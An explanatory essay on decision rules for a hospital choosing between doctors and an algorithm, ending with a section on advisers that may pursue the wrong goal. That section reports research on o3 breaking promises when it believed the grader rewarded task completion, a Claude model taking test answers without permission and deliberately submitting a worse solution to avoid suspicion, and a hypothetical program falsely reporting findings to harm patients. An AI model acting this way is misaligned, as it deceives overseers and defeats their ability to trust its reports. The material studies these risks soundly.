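Only the best and worst losses matter, so losses of 100, 100, 400 rank equally with losses of 100, 400, 400. Yet most people would say the first set is better, since it is never worse and is sometimes better. According to the post, adding this requirement makes the assumptions contradict one another. A hospital that refuses to use probabilities therefore has to give up something that sounds like common sense.

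Minimax regret avoids this result, because regret depends on which state brings which loss. It has a different weakness, which the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Suppose that in the example with the first two states, where the algorithm won on regret, the hospital could also hire a panel of outside specialists. The panel would have a loss of 150 in ordinary cases and 200 under the unfamiliar disease. The best available loss under the disease is now 200, so the doctors' largest regret rises to 80 and the algorithm's to 100. The panel's is also 100. Under minimax regret, the hospital should now choose its doctors instead of the algorithm, although the only change is the option of hiring a panel it doesn't want.

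Defenders of regret can answer that the panel does change the situation, because it shows that much of the loss under the disease was avoidable. That explains the reversal, but the reversal also gives a vendor or manager another way to steer the result, since they could propose a third candidate that they don't expect anyone to choose.

### Sending some patients to each

So far the hospital has had to choose one decision-maker for everyone. If it can send a share x of its patients to the algorithm at random, it can lower its largest regret. With the hidden fault on the list, the regret is 50(1 − x) in ordinary cases and 300x if the fault exists. Raising x reduces one and increases the other, so the largest regret is smallest when they are equal:

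50(1 − x) = 300x, which gives x = 1/7

Sending one seventh of the patients to the algorithm reduces the largest regret from 50 to about 43. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) gives the general formula for this share as U/(U − L), where U is the most the new option could gain over the old one and L, a negative number, is the most it could lose. With U = 50 and L = −300, the formula also gives one seventh.

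The split implies a probability for the fault, even though the calculation uses none. If the fault had a probability of one seventh and ordinary cases had the rest, the doctors and the algorithm would have the same expected regret, about 43. Wald showed more generally that, under weak conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice on average for some "least favorable" set of probabilities. A hospital that sends one seventh of its patients to the algorithm is therefore acting as if the fault had a 14 percent chance, nearly three times the 5 percent used above, while one that follows plain minimax and keeps its doctors is acting as if the unfamiliar disease were certain to spread.

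Splitting the patients doesn't help under every rule. Under expected loss, moving each patient to the algorithm lowers the average loss, so the hospital should move them all. Under minimax it should move none, because the algorithm does even worse than the doctors in the doctors' worst state. A mixture can reduce the largest loss when the two candidates have different worst states. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side and the other wins if they don't. A player who always picks the same side can lose every time. If she tosses a coin instead, her average loss is zero whatever her opponent picks.

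The economist Charles Manski has made the fullest case for splitting. In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013), he imagines a fatal disease with two possible treatments, only one of which works, and nobody knows which. Giving everyone the same treatment will save either everybody or nobody, while giving each treatment to half the people will certainly save half. *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009) showed that when nobody knows which of two treatments is better, minimax regret always leads to a split, unless there are large fixed costs or moral objections to treating people differently.

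Manski also argues that splitting helps people learn. If the hospital assigns patients to the algorithm at random, it finds out what happens to the patients whom only the algorithm would treat, which it can't learn from its past records. It can then change the algorithm's share for the next group. For example, if the first year's results ruled out the hidden fault, the largest possible loss from switching would fall from 300 to 20, and the algorithm's share would rise from one seventh to five sevenths.

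One objection is that two patients with identical charts may get different treatment because of a coin toss. Manski replies that they were treated equally in the sense that each had the same chance. That may be little comfort to a patient who gets the worse decision-maker, though patients' treatment already depends on which doctor is on duty.

Manski has also compared clinical judgment with written guidelines, which resemble the hospital's algorithm in applying the same rule to everyone. In *Patient Care under Uncertainty* (2019), he notes that clinicians can see everything a guideline takes into account and more. If they predicted outcomes well and aimed at the patient's good, they would do at least as well as the guideline. But decades of research following Meehl suggest that their predictions are often poor. Manski therefore sees a choice between two imperfect systems, which the existing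 evidence doesn't settle. He also worries less than most about doctors treating similar patients differently. If nobody knows which treatment is better, variation spreads the risk, while a uniform guideline could give every patient the worse one.

That is a fair point against strict uniformity, but accidental variation is a poor substitute for a planned split. Doctors don't choose treatments at random, so differences in their patients' results may reflect which patients each doctor sees more than how well the treatments work.

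### When the data give only a range

So far, the hospital has known the exact loss in each state. When outcomes are missing, as they are for people whom a judge detained, the data may give only upper and lower limits. Suppose the doctors' payoff per patient is between 0.25 and 0.35 and the algorithm's is between 0.20 and 0.50, where higher is better.

| Rule | Comparison | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | lowest scores: 0.25 for the doctors, 0.20 for the algorithm | Doctors |
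| Best case only | highest scores: 0.35 and 0.50 | Algorithm |
| Minimax regret | most that the choice could forgo: 0.25 with the doctors, 0.15 with the algorithm | Algorithm |
| Keep current care unless the new option is certainly better | the algorithm could be 0.15 worse | Doctors |
| Minimax regret with splitting | 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15) | 62.5 percent to the algorithm |

Cui describes all of these rules and concludes that when the data leave this kind of gap, a decision can be optimal only according to a particular rule, not in an absolute sense. All the rules lead to the same decision once the data show which option is better, so the choice of rule matters only while that is in doubt.

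Doubt can be widespread even with a lot of data. Cui used a survey of 3,010 young American men to study who would earn more by continuing their education after high school. Men who choose college may differ from others in ways the survey didn't record, so Cui calculated limits on the effect instead of a single estimate. College clearly helped only 323 of the men, whose lower limits were above zero. For one type of student, the best-case rule favored college, while maximin and minimax regret both favored stopping at high school.

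Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study someone who must decide whether to replace an existing policy but may be unable to tell which choice is better, however much data they have. The weakest standard test of a decision rule is *admissibility*, which a rule passes unless another rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. In their setting every rule passes, including absurd ones, because when the same data are compatible with both a benefit and a harm, any change to a rule that improves the result in one state makes it worse in another.

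They also prove that maximin leads to keeping the existing policy whatever the data show. The new policy does harm in at least one possible state, and any rule that sometimes adopts it does worse in that state than a rule that never does. A hospital that followed maximin would therefore have to ignore the result of any trial of the algorithm. Savage made a similar criticism of the rule in 1951. Andrews and Chen's certificates avoid the problem because they are based on the worst case among only those states that the data leave plausible.

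Minimax regret does respond to the data, but it may not give a single answer. When the limits are wide enough, Montiel Olea and colleagues find infinitely many minimax regret rules, which can lead to different policies from the same data. All of these rules involve some randomization, which can be difficult in practice, so the researchers work out which one randomizes least often.

Yata (2023) shows in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* that the answer can be a plain yes or no when the limits are narrow compared with the random error in the data. A program in Burkina Faso had built schools in the 132 highest-scoring villages on a list of 293, and Yata used minimax regret to decide whether to build in the top fifth of the remaining villages. Under plausible assumptions about how much the effect of a school could vary with a village's score, the rule implied that building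 there would not be cost-effective.

### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst?

The economist John Harsanyi made a well-known objection to judging options by their worst outcome. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose its basic institutions by this rule, which he called maximin. Harsanyi (1975) replied with an example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but has to fly to Chicago to get it. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Maximin therefore requires her to stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job, and would also forbid her ever to cross a street.

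Harsanyi's basic objection is that a choice shouldn't depend entirely on an unlikely event "regardless of how little probability" one gives it. In the hospital's first table, minimax would favor the doctors even if the unfamiliar disease had only one chance in a million of spreading, because their loss would be 20 lower than the algorithm's if it did spread. Choosing the doctors would almost certainly lead to 50 extra wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. Harsanyi adds that maximin is sensible only where maximizing expected utility would lead to nearly the same choice.

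Savage came to agree. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, lists minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices" and makes personal probabilities central to statistics.

Sunstein thinks this criticism assumes too much, because in Harsanyi's example everyone knows that planes rarely crash. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people sometimes can't assign any probability to the outcomes they face, and Sunstein holds that such cases exist, though they are rare. Critics often object that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this objection makes sense only if the chooser has probabilities to disregard.

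Milton Friedman and other economists denied that probabilities are ever missing, because they thought every choice reveals an implicit one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strange noises, and an observer could infer probabilities from those choices. It doesn't follow that the dogs know the odds, or that anyone should rely on the inferred numbers.

People also don't always choose as if they had probabilities in mind. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. Ellsberg regarded such choices as deliberate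 and orderly. They show that many thoughtful people dislike unknown odds, but not that the hospital should accept a higher average loss for its patients to avoid them.

According to Sunstein's summary, Rawls defended maximin only when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and faces alternatives with outcomes that are hard to accept. The hospital doesn't meet the second condition, because it should care a great deal about making 50 fewer wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. When all three conditions hold, the advice to follow maximin is close to trivial, because the chooser gives up almost nothing they value by being cautious.

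Sunstein therefore asks how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much the chooser gives up by avoiding it. If the hidden fault is left out, minimax reduces the hospital's largest loss by 20 but does 50 worse in ordinary cases, which is not worthwhile unless the disease is very likely. Once the fault is included, minimax reduces the largest loss by 120 and still does only 50 worse in ordinary cases, so the case for the doctors is much stronger. This reasoning needs no exact probabilities and is similar to minimax regret.

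The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to start slowly. The hospital can give the algorithm more patients next year if it proves sound, but it can't undo a year of fatal bleeding. This risk is a weaker reason to stay with the doctors indefinitely, because a stroke after a doctor wrongly withholds the drug can't be undone either. Irreversibility favors caution only to the extent that the new option's harms are harder to reverse than the old one's, for instance because a faulty program could spread to fifty hospitals before anyone noticed.

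The hospital may also be able to choose without defending an exact figure, such as 5 percent, for the probability of the hidden fault. If the probability of the disease is still 0.15, the algorithm has the lower expected loss whenever the fault's probability is below about 11 percent. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even analysis when people know the range of a quantity but not its exact value. By the earlier calculation for rare failures, finding no such fault in a proper search of about 25 comparable hospitals would be enough to put its rate below 11 percent with 95 percent confidence.

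If the range extends to both sides of the break-even point, the hospital can compare each option's expected loss at the worst probability in the range, instead of its loss in the worst state. *Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018) describes methods of this kind as a middle ground. Engineers who need high reliability often design for the worst possible state, but critics find this "too pessimistic to be practical" because it ignores how unlikely many things are to go wrong together. If the fault's probability is between 1 and 10 percent, the algorithm's largest expected loss is 122.5, against 127 for the doctors, so the rule favors the algorithm. If the range goes up to 15 percent, the algorithm's largest expected loss rises to 140 and the rule favors the doctors.

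Another compromise is to choose the lowest expected loss subject to a ceiling on the loss in any one state. Wald thought that such limits might be desirable when some errors cost lives and others only money. There is some evidence that ordinary people think this way. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people chose how to distribute income. Most rejected both the highest average and Rawls's focus on the worst-off, and preferred the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. With the three states and probabilities above, different ceilings would lead to these splits:

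| Highest acceptable loss in any state | Share of patients sent to the algorithm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | All | 105 |
| 300 | Two thirds | 112 |
| 290 | Half | 116 |
| 280 | None | 127 |

Capping the possible loss at 300 keeps about two thirds of the algorithm's advantage and cuts its largest possible loss by a quarter. No split can guarantee a loss below 280, because the doctors already lose that much if the unfamiliar disease spreads.

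## What follows if the human sees less of each case but can choose what to look at?

A busy doctor reads only part of a patient's chart, while a program can read all of it. But the doctor can decide what to look at, and can ask one patient a question she would never ask another. Whether this makes up for reading less depends mostly on what she knows before she starts.

### A reader who can't cover the whole chart

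Manny (2026), in *Cognitive Legitimacy & Algorithmic Legitimacy Shift (ALS)*, argues for the algorithm using the minimax rule, which compares decision-makers by their worst case. Manny, a pseudonymous author, published the note on the website of a group called Ghost Drift.

Suppose that a chart has J entries and that the drug is safe only if every entry is in order. The doctor has time to read B of them. She reads those perfectly and may choose them however she likes. She makes an error if she gives the drug when an entry is bad, or withholds it when they are all fine. Her smallest possible worst-case error follows in four steps:

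1. If she finds a bad entry, she withholds the drug. If everything she reads is fine, she gives it with some probability p.
2. When the whole chart is in order, she is wrong with probability 1 − p.
3. When one entry is bad, it may be the one she is least likely to read. She then misses it with probability at least 1 − B/J, so she wrongly gives the drug with probability at least (1 − B/J)p.
4. Raising p reduces the first error and increases the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest when they are equal, which happens at p = 1/(2 − B/J).

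Both errors are then

(1 − B/J) / (2 − B/J)

If she reads 8 of the 10 entries, this is 0.2/1.2, or one in six. She can achieve it by picking the eight at random and, when they all look fine, giving the drug with probability 5/6.

The algorithm takes m readings of every entry, each a number between −1 and 1. Readings of a good entry average at least μ, and readings of a bad one at most −μ, but a share α of all readings may be corrupted in any way. At worst, this leaves a net signal of D = (1 − α)μ − α. The algorithm averages the readings for each entry and gives the drug only if no average is negative. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray, it misjudges any one entry with probability at most exp(−mD²/2). For the whole chart,

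error ≤ J × exp(−mD²/2)

Suppose that clean readings are always right, so μ is 1, and that a quarter of readings are corrupted. D is then 0.5. With ten entries and 33 readings of each, the limit is 0.162, just below the doctor's worst case of one in six. Further readings push the limit towards zero, while the doctor's worst case doesn't change.

The mathematics is correct, but the algorithm does better mainly because, in the model, it can read every entry. A program limited to eight entries would have the same minimum error as the doctor. Two doctors who read five entries each would cover the whole chart and, since doctors in the model read perfectly, make no errors.

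Aiming for the best worst case would also make the doctor worse on average. Suppose one chart in ten has a single bad entry, which is equally likely to be any of the chart's ten entries. She is wrong about 2 percent of patients if she gives the drug whenever the eight entries she reads look fine, but about 17 percent if she follows the minimax strategy, mostly because she then turns away one in six of the patients who should get the drug. If she knows where problems usually occur and can choose eight entries that include 95 percent of the bad ones, giving the drug whenever those eight look fine makes her wrong about only one patient in 200.

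The algorithm's guarantee also depends on many independent readings of each entry. A chart may have only one recent kidney test, not the 33 the algorithm needs. When the laboratory changes the units of its blood test, every reading is off in the same way, and averaging doesn't help. Even with independent readings, the guarantee weakens as corruption increases. If 40 percent of readings are corrupted instead of a quarter, D falls to 0.2 and the algorithm needs 205 readings of each entry. It loses the guarantee when the corrupted share reaches μ/(1 + μ), which is half in this example.

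The hospital can't check the assumption that matters most to it, which is that the algorithm follows exactly the rule in the proof. Cryptography can show that a stated program ran, but nobody can write down a neural network's rule in a form like "average each entry and look for a negative". If the hospital adds a state in which the program does something else, the program's worst-case error could be as high as 1. Under the minimax rule, the hospital would then choose the doctor.

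Manny calls whichever decision-maker has the lower worst-case error "strictly more legitimate (in the minimax sense)". This name is misleading, because the theorem doesn't depend on who appointed the decision-maker or whether a patient can appeal. An impostor who read charts more thoroughly than the hospital's doctors might make fewer errors, but he would have no right to prescribe. "More reliable in the worst case" would be accurate, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold.

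### The value of asking the right question

Defenders of human judgment claim that a doctor can find the one fact that matters, but rarely that doctors read more than programs do. Meehl's example of such a fact is a regular moviegoer's newly broken leg. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) begins with a version of that example by the surgeon Atul Gawande, who writes that "No formula can take into account the infinite range of such exceptional events."

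In their model, both evaluators see a patient's standard information, such as test results. There are also n extra yes-or-no features, which might include her religious practices or data from a fitness tracker. Each combination of features has its own outcome. The algorithm reads the same extra features for every patient. The human reads fewer, but they can be different for each patient. Each evaluator then estimates a patient's outcome as the average for all patients who match her on everything that evaluator has read. Both know these averages correctly.

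Iakovlev and Liang assume that the conversation between doctor and patient brings up the features that most improve the patient's payoff, rather than modeling the conversation itself. The "value of context" is how much better off she is than with an evaluator who learns none of the extra features.

They also make two assumptions about what the patient believes. First, she has no idea which extra features matter or in which direction, so swapping their labels would change nothing for her. Second, she believes a longer list of features provides more ways to describe her but doesn't make her outcome any more predictable overall.

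Under these assumptions, the expected value of context shrinks to zero as the number of features grows. Suppose there are 20 extra features and the doctor learns two of them. Her estimate is an average over the 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations that fit what she knows. If the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of that average (how much it typically varies) is only 1/512 of the standard deviation of a single outcome. She can choose among 211 sets of up to two features, and the most favorable set moves her estimate further than a typical one would, but still by less than 1 percent of the standard deviation of a single outcome. With more features, she has far more sets to choose from, but the averages vary so much less that even the most favorable set moves her estimate by a smaller amount.

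The result also holds for the patient who has the most to gain from context, which matters to a hospital that a single patient could sue. It still holds if patients choose what to reveal and the doctor takes their motives into account.

### Who should prefer the algorithm?

Better information spreads estimates out without changing their average. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and a further test would change this to 20 or 80 percent with equal probability. If the payoff is minus the squared error, the test raises the expected payoff from −0.25 to −0.16. A payoff that benefits from spread in this way is called convex. Iakovlev and Liang show that a patient with a convex payoff should prefer the algorithm once there are enough features, even if her conversation with the human would go as well as possible.

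With a concave payoff, the opposite is true. Suppose an employer pays a worker whatever an evaluator thinks he is worth, and the worker dislikes risk, so he would rather have $50 for certain than an even chance of $20 or $80. He should prefer the human evaluator because she will learn less about him.

The number of features needed depends on how sharply the payoff curves. In Iakovlev and Liang's main example, the human reads 10 percent of the features, the algorithm reads 90 percent, and the payoff's slope is never more than 50 times its curvature. They conclude that 14 features are enough.

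That number relies on a mistake in the 2024 proof. To limit how much the human can gain by choosing features, the proof uses the variance of her estimates where it should use the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and much larger here. The value of context still vanishes, but 14 features are not always enough. In one example that meets all the stated conditions, outcomes are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the payoff is 40z + z²/2, where z is the evaluator's estimate. With 14 features, the algorithm reads 12 and gains 0.125, while the best-case human reads one and gains about 0.5. With the corrected limit, the example needs about 25 features. The algorithm must also read a share of them above the midpoint between the human's share and 100 percent, which is 55 percent here.

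This correction matters less to someone who only wants accuracy. The human in the counterexample gains because she hears the one fact that makes the patient look best. If the payoff is minus the squared error, the algorithm with 14 features removes a quarter of the error, while the best-case human removes about 3 percent.

The hospital's own scoring is outside the theorem, because it isn't curved. A better estimate of a patient's chance of benefiting has no effect on the score unless it crosses 50 percent and changes the decision. Suppose that 60 percent of patients with the same standard information would benefit from the blood thinner, so treating them all scores 0.20 per patient. If each combination of extra features independently has a 60 percent chance of being one that benefits, the model gives these scores:

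| Extra features | Doctor reads | Algorithm reads | Doctor's score | Algorithm's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 4 | 36 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With 20 features, the algorithm's estimate averages four combinations, so it can identify many patients who probably won't benefit. With 100 features, it averages 1,024 combinations, so the estimate is nearly always close to 60 percent and the algorithm treats practically everyone, just as the doctor does. As the number of features grows, the algorithm's extra reading also stops helping, but more slowly than the doctor's questions do.

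This happens because the patient in the model believes that one person's outcome is no more informative about someone who differs in a single feature than about someone who differs in all of them. An algorithm with 18 inputs would then need records of patients with each of the 262,144 possible charts, and one with 90 inputs would need more patients than have ever lived. Iakovlev and Liang avoid this problem by assuming that both evaluators already know the correct averages. Real programs can learn from far fewer records because similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, and doctors use the same regularity when they decide what to ask.

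Iakovlev and Liang could reply that their assumptions describe what the patient believes, not how the body works. A patient may well not know which of her habits affect her treatment. But the hospital is making the choice, and its doctors know much more than she does about which facts matter.

### Does the broken leg survive?

Context keeps its value when someone knows in advance what a feature means. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and is now being checked for thyroid disease. She knows this raises her risk, and telling the doctor will change the diagnosis however many other features there are. Context can also remain valuable if only a few features matter and the patient can mention them all. If a job depends on ten facts about a candidate, an interviewer can ask about all ten.

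Everyone knows what a broken leg means, so the theorem doesn't refute Meehl's example. But it does count against the broader hope that a doctor who gets to know her patient will find something important without knowing what to look for. Iakovlev and Liang show that once the evaluator accounts for the features with known effects, the expected value of the remaining context still vanishes.

For a blood thinner, a stomach ulcer is like the broken leg. A doctor who found ten ulcers in every 100 patients by asking about stomach pain would score 0.30 per patient, the same as the earlier doctor who withheld the drug from ten patients because they looked pale. The algorithm in the table also scored 0.30, using 18 features whose meaning nobody knew beforehand.

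But if the hospital knows that ulcers matter, it can add them to the algorithm's list. The doctor's lasting advantage is in facts that are too rare or too varied to list, but whose meaning is obvious once somebody mentions them. That advantage depends on how common such facts are. If the drug will harm one patient in 100 because of such a fact, a doctor who always notices adds only 0.01 to the average score, but may still prevent a death.

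There is some evidence that context helps in practice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists performed better on average when they had contextual information about the patient. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history. The history brought their judgments closer to a fully informed benchmark when they saw no AI prediction, and it helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. This pattern reversed when they also saw an AI prediction. These findings fit the exception in Iakovlev and Liang's model, because training teaches radiologists what a patient's history implies for an X-ray.

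The balance can also change as medicine advances. Iakovlev and Liang imagine a program that diagnoses accurately from an image using patterns nobody can describe. No conversation could convey that information, so the program has the advantage. If researchers later trace the patterns to a few well-defined features, a doctor can check those features herself.

Iakovlev and Liang noted in 2024 that language models, like people, can hold a conversation, and suggested reading their result as a comparison between a fixed list of inputs and a dialogue. On that reading, a patient who wants accuracy should prefer a program with a long fixed list to a chat with ChatGPT that reveals less about her. But a program can now use a fixed list and also ask questions. Utah's prescription chatbot already asks patients about new symptoms, and a similar program with access to the full chart could read everything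 and then ask about whatever was missing. A doctor would still have the advantage of noticing things the patient doesn't think to mention, such as how pale she looks.

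## How much should be handed to an algorithm that may be pursuing the wrong goal?

A program that reads patients' whole charts can identify the people a drug will harm as easily as the people it will help. Better information nearly always improves the program's decisions when its goal matches the hospital's, but it can make the program more dangerous if the program is in effect pursuing some other goal.

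### A perfectly informed adviser

An invented case shows how much the goal matters. Suppose that a share p of patients would benefit from the blood thinner and that it would harm the rest. An adviser knows exactly which patients are which. With probability q, the adviser is aligned and recommends the drug for everyone it would help, which earns p per patient. Otherwise, at worst, it recommends the drug for everyone it would harm, which loses 1 − p. A hospital that always follows the advice can therefore expect, at worst,

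q × p − (1 − q) × (1 − p) = p + q − 1

If p is 4/9, this comes to q − 5/9. Treating nobody yields 0, so following the adviser is better than that only if q is above 5/9. If the hospital's doctors average 0.2 per patient in this group, q has to be above about 0.76 for the adviser to do better than they do. By this calculation, a hospital that is 75 percent sure an all-knowing adviser has the right goal should still keep its doctors.

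A less accurate adviser does less good if it is aligned and less harm if it is misaligned. Suppose the adviser judges each patient correctly with probability c. Its result per patient is p + c − 1 if it is aligned and p − c if it is misaligned. With p = 0.44, raising c from 0.8 to 1 improves the aligned adviser's result from 0.24 to 0.44 and worsens the misaligned adviser's from −0.36 to −0.56. On average, each extra point of accuracy changes the hospital's result by 2q − 1 points, where q is the probability that the adviser is aligned, so more accuracy helps only if q is above one half.

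### Why good scores leave the goal open

The hospital wants to estimate q from the program's record, but a misaligned program may also have a good record. Suppose q starts at 0.7. If a trial has a 50% chance of exposing a misaligned program, a clean trial raises q to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.82, which is enough to justify replacing the doctors. If a misaligned program always behaves perfectly when graded, a clean trial leaves q at 0.7.

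*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for this problem in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model might learn to do what the developers intended, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Nobody can tell from the model's behavior which one it learned while the grader is rewarding what the developers intended.

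The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed the grader would reward. They used versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers used training because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognize a test.

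Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table gives the share of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Under the second condition, the later version broke its promise in 9 percent of attempts, compared with 24 percent for the early version. Testing only under that condition would have suggested that the later version was more honest. The first condition showed that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

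Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on two models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one, coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The method therefore seems to detect something real, though it needed a lot of adjustment to work. The main result comes from a single training run and from short tasks, and the extra documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The result doesn't show that the finished o3, after safety training, breaks its promises this often.

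Newer models also show signs of the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model obtained a test's answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that several leading models behaved in ways consistent with hidden aims in controlled tests.

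A simple risk formula can't detect that it is being tested, so it can't behave differently during a test. It can still learn the wrong thing. One program that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray. The hospital could expose that kind of error by testing the program on X-rays from elsewhere. If a program can recognize tests, more tests of the same kind may not expose its errors.

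### Limiting what the algorithm can do

If the hospital can't establish the program's goal, it can try to limit the damage a bad goal would do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) analyze two ways to do this. Their model uses the same scoring as the hospital.

The hospital knows what share of each group of patients would benefit, but not how the other information on their charts relates to benefit. It sets a treatment rate for each group, so the program chooses who gets the drug but not how many. The hospital also limits how revealing the program's information can be. The program then picks the patients using the exact relationship between that information and benefit. In the best case, the program is aligned and the information is as helpful as the hospital's limits allow. In the worst case, the program is misaligned and the information is as useful as possible for doing harm.

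The hospital combines the two cases using a worst-case weight, as in Hurwicz's criterion. This weight is separate from the probability of misalignment, so a hospital that thinks misalignment unlikely might still choose a high weight because it can't defend any particular value of q.

Suppose 40 of 90 patients would benefit from the drug and the program may use any information. If the hospital sets the number treated at 40, an aligned program scores 40 points, but a misaligned one can choose 40 patients whom the drug will harm and score −40. Treating nobody scores 0. In the hospital's usual group, where 60 of 100 would benefit, treating everyone scores 20. Letting the program choose 60 patients scores 60 at best and −20 at worst, so the hospital could again gain 40 points or lose 40 compared with treating everyone.

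Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted information, each point added to the best case takes one point off the worst case in every group. On a graph of best-case against worst-case payoffs, the hospital's undominated options form a straight line with a slope of −1, from ignoring the program at one end to relying on it fully at the other. The hospital should therefore rely fully on the program if its worst-case weight is below one half and ignore it if the weight is above one half. Changing the treatment rate moves the hospital along the line but can't improve the one-for-one trade-off.

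The treatment rate is still worth fixing, because otherwise a misaligned program could treat all 50 patients whom the drug would harm. In the invented case with the perfect adviser, a fixed rate of 4/9 changes the hospital's expected result to p(2q − 1). Using the adviser is then better than treating nobody if q is above 0.5, down from 0.56, and better than relying on the doctors if q is above 0.725, down from 0.76.

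### Restricting information in one direction

Limits on information can improve the terms. Fudenberg and Liang give the example of a group in which 4/9 would benefit and a cautious chooser whose worst-case weight is 5/8. With unrestricted information and a treatment rate of 4/9, the score is

5/8 × (−4/9) + 3/8 × 4/9 = −1/9

which is worse than treating nobody. Now suppose the program receives only information that can never single out patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting. Among the 90 patients, the most revealing information of this kind would separate 15 who are certain to benefit from 75 of whom only 25 would. The hospital sets the treatment rate at 15 patients, or 1/6. An aligned program treats the 15 who are certain to benefit and earns 1/6 per patient. A misaligned program has to choose from the other 75, so it helps 5 people while harming 10, and loses 1/18 per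 patient. The score is now

5/8 × (−1/18) + 3/8 × 1/6 = 1/36

This is a small gain, but it is the best that anyone with this weight can do in this group.

The program is allowed to learn that a patient will certainly benefit, but not that she will certainly be harmed. An aligned program needs the first kind of information to choose whom to treat, while a misaligned program would mainly use the second. In a group where most people benefit, the hospital treats everyone by default and uses the program to find the exceptions. The program is then allowed to learn that a patient will certainly be harmed, but not that she will certainly benefit, because a misaligned program would use that information to withhold the drug from her.

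For groups in which fewer than half benefit, the best lower limit on a patient's chance of benefiting is

1 − √((1 − p)/(2w))

where w is the worst-case weight. With p at 4/9 and w at 5/8, this gives 1/3. The formula applies while w is between (1 − p)/2 and 1/(2(1 − p)), or 0.28 and 0.9 in this group. Below that range the hospital should impose no limit, and above it the hospital should not use the program. Controlling the information has therefore raised the weight at which the hospital gives up on the program from 0.5 to 0.9.

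Controlling information this precisely would be hard on a real ward. The hospital would have to know that no combination of chart entries identifies people with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, but in the model it doesn't know how those entries relate to benefit. Nobody meant to give the pneumonia program information about which hospital had taken each X-ray, but it could identify the hospital from the image. Fudenberg and Liang assume that suitable information is always available, and leave deriving the possible limits from real data to later work. Until someone does that, the treatment rate is the more dependable control, because the hospital can check it by counting.

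Checking the program's claims against known facts is a weaker safeguard. An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), has an example in which the program reports its findings and the designer, here a hospital, decides whom to treat. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients would benefit from treatment, and that a new test separates exactly those 40 from the other 60. The program falsely reports that nobody in the group of 40 would benefit and that two thirds of the 60 would. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the report agrees with the known total. The hospital treats the 60 and harms all of them.

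### Which patients to hand over first

A hospital doesn't have to make the same choice for everyone. Fudenberg and Liang show that it should rely on the program first in groups where about half the patients would benefit, and last in groups where nearly everyone or hardly anyone would. Their example has three age groups, and their formulas give these cutoffs:

| Age group | Share who benefit | Worst-case weight up to which information needs no limit | Worst-case weight above which to ignore the program |
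|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

A hospital with a weight of 0.6 would let the program use limited information to choose among patients aged 75 or under, and would give the drug to nobody over 75.

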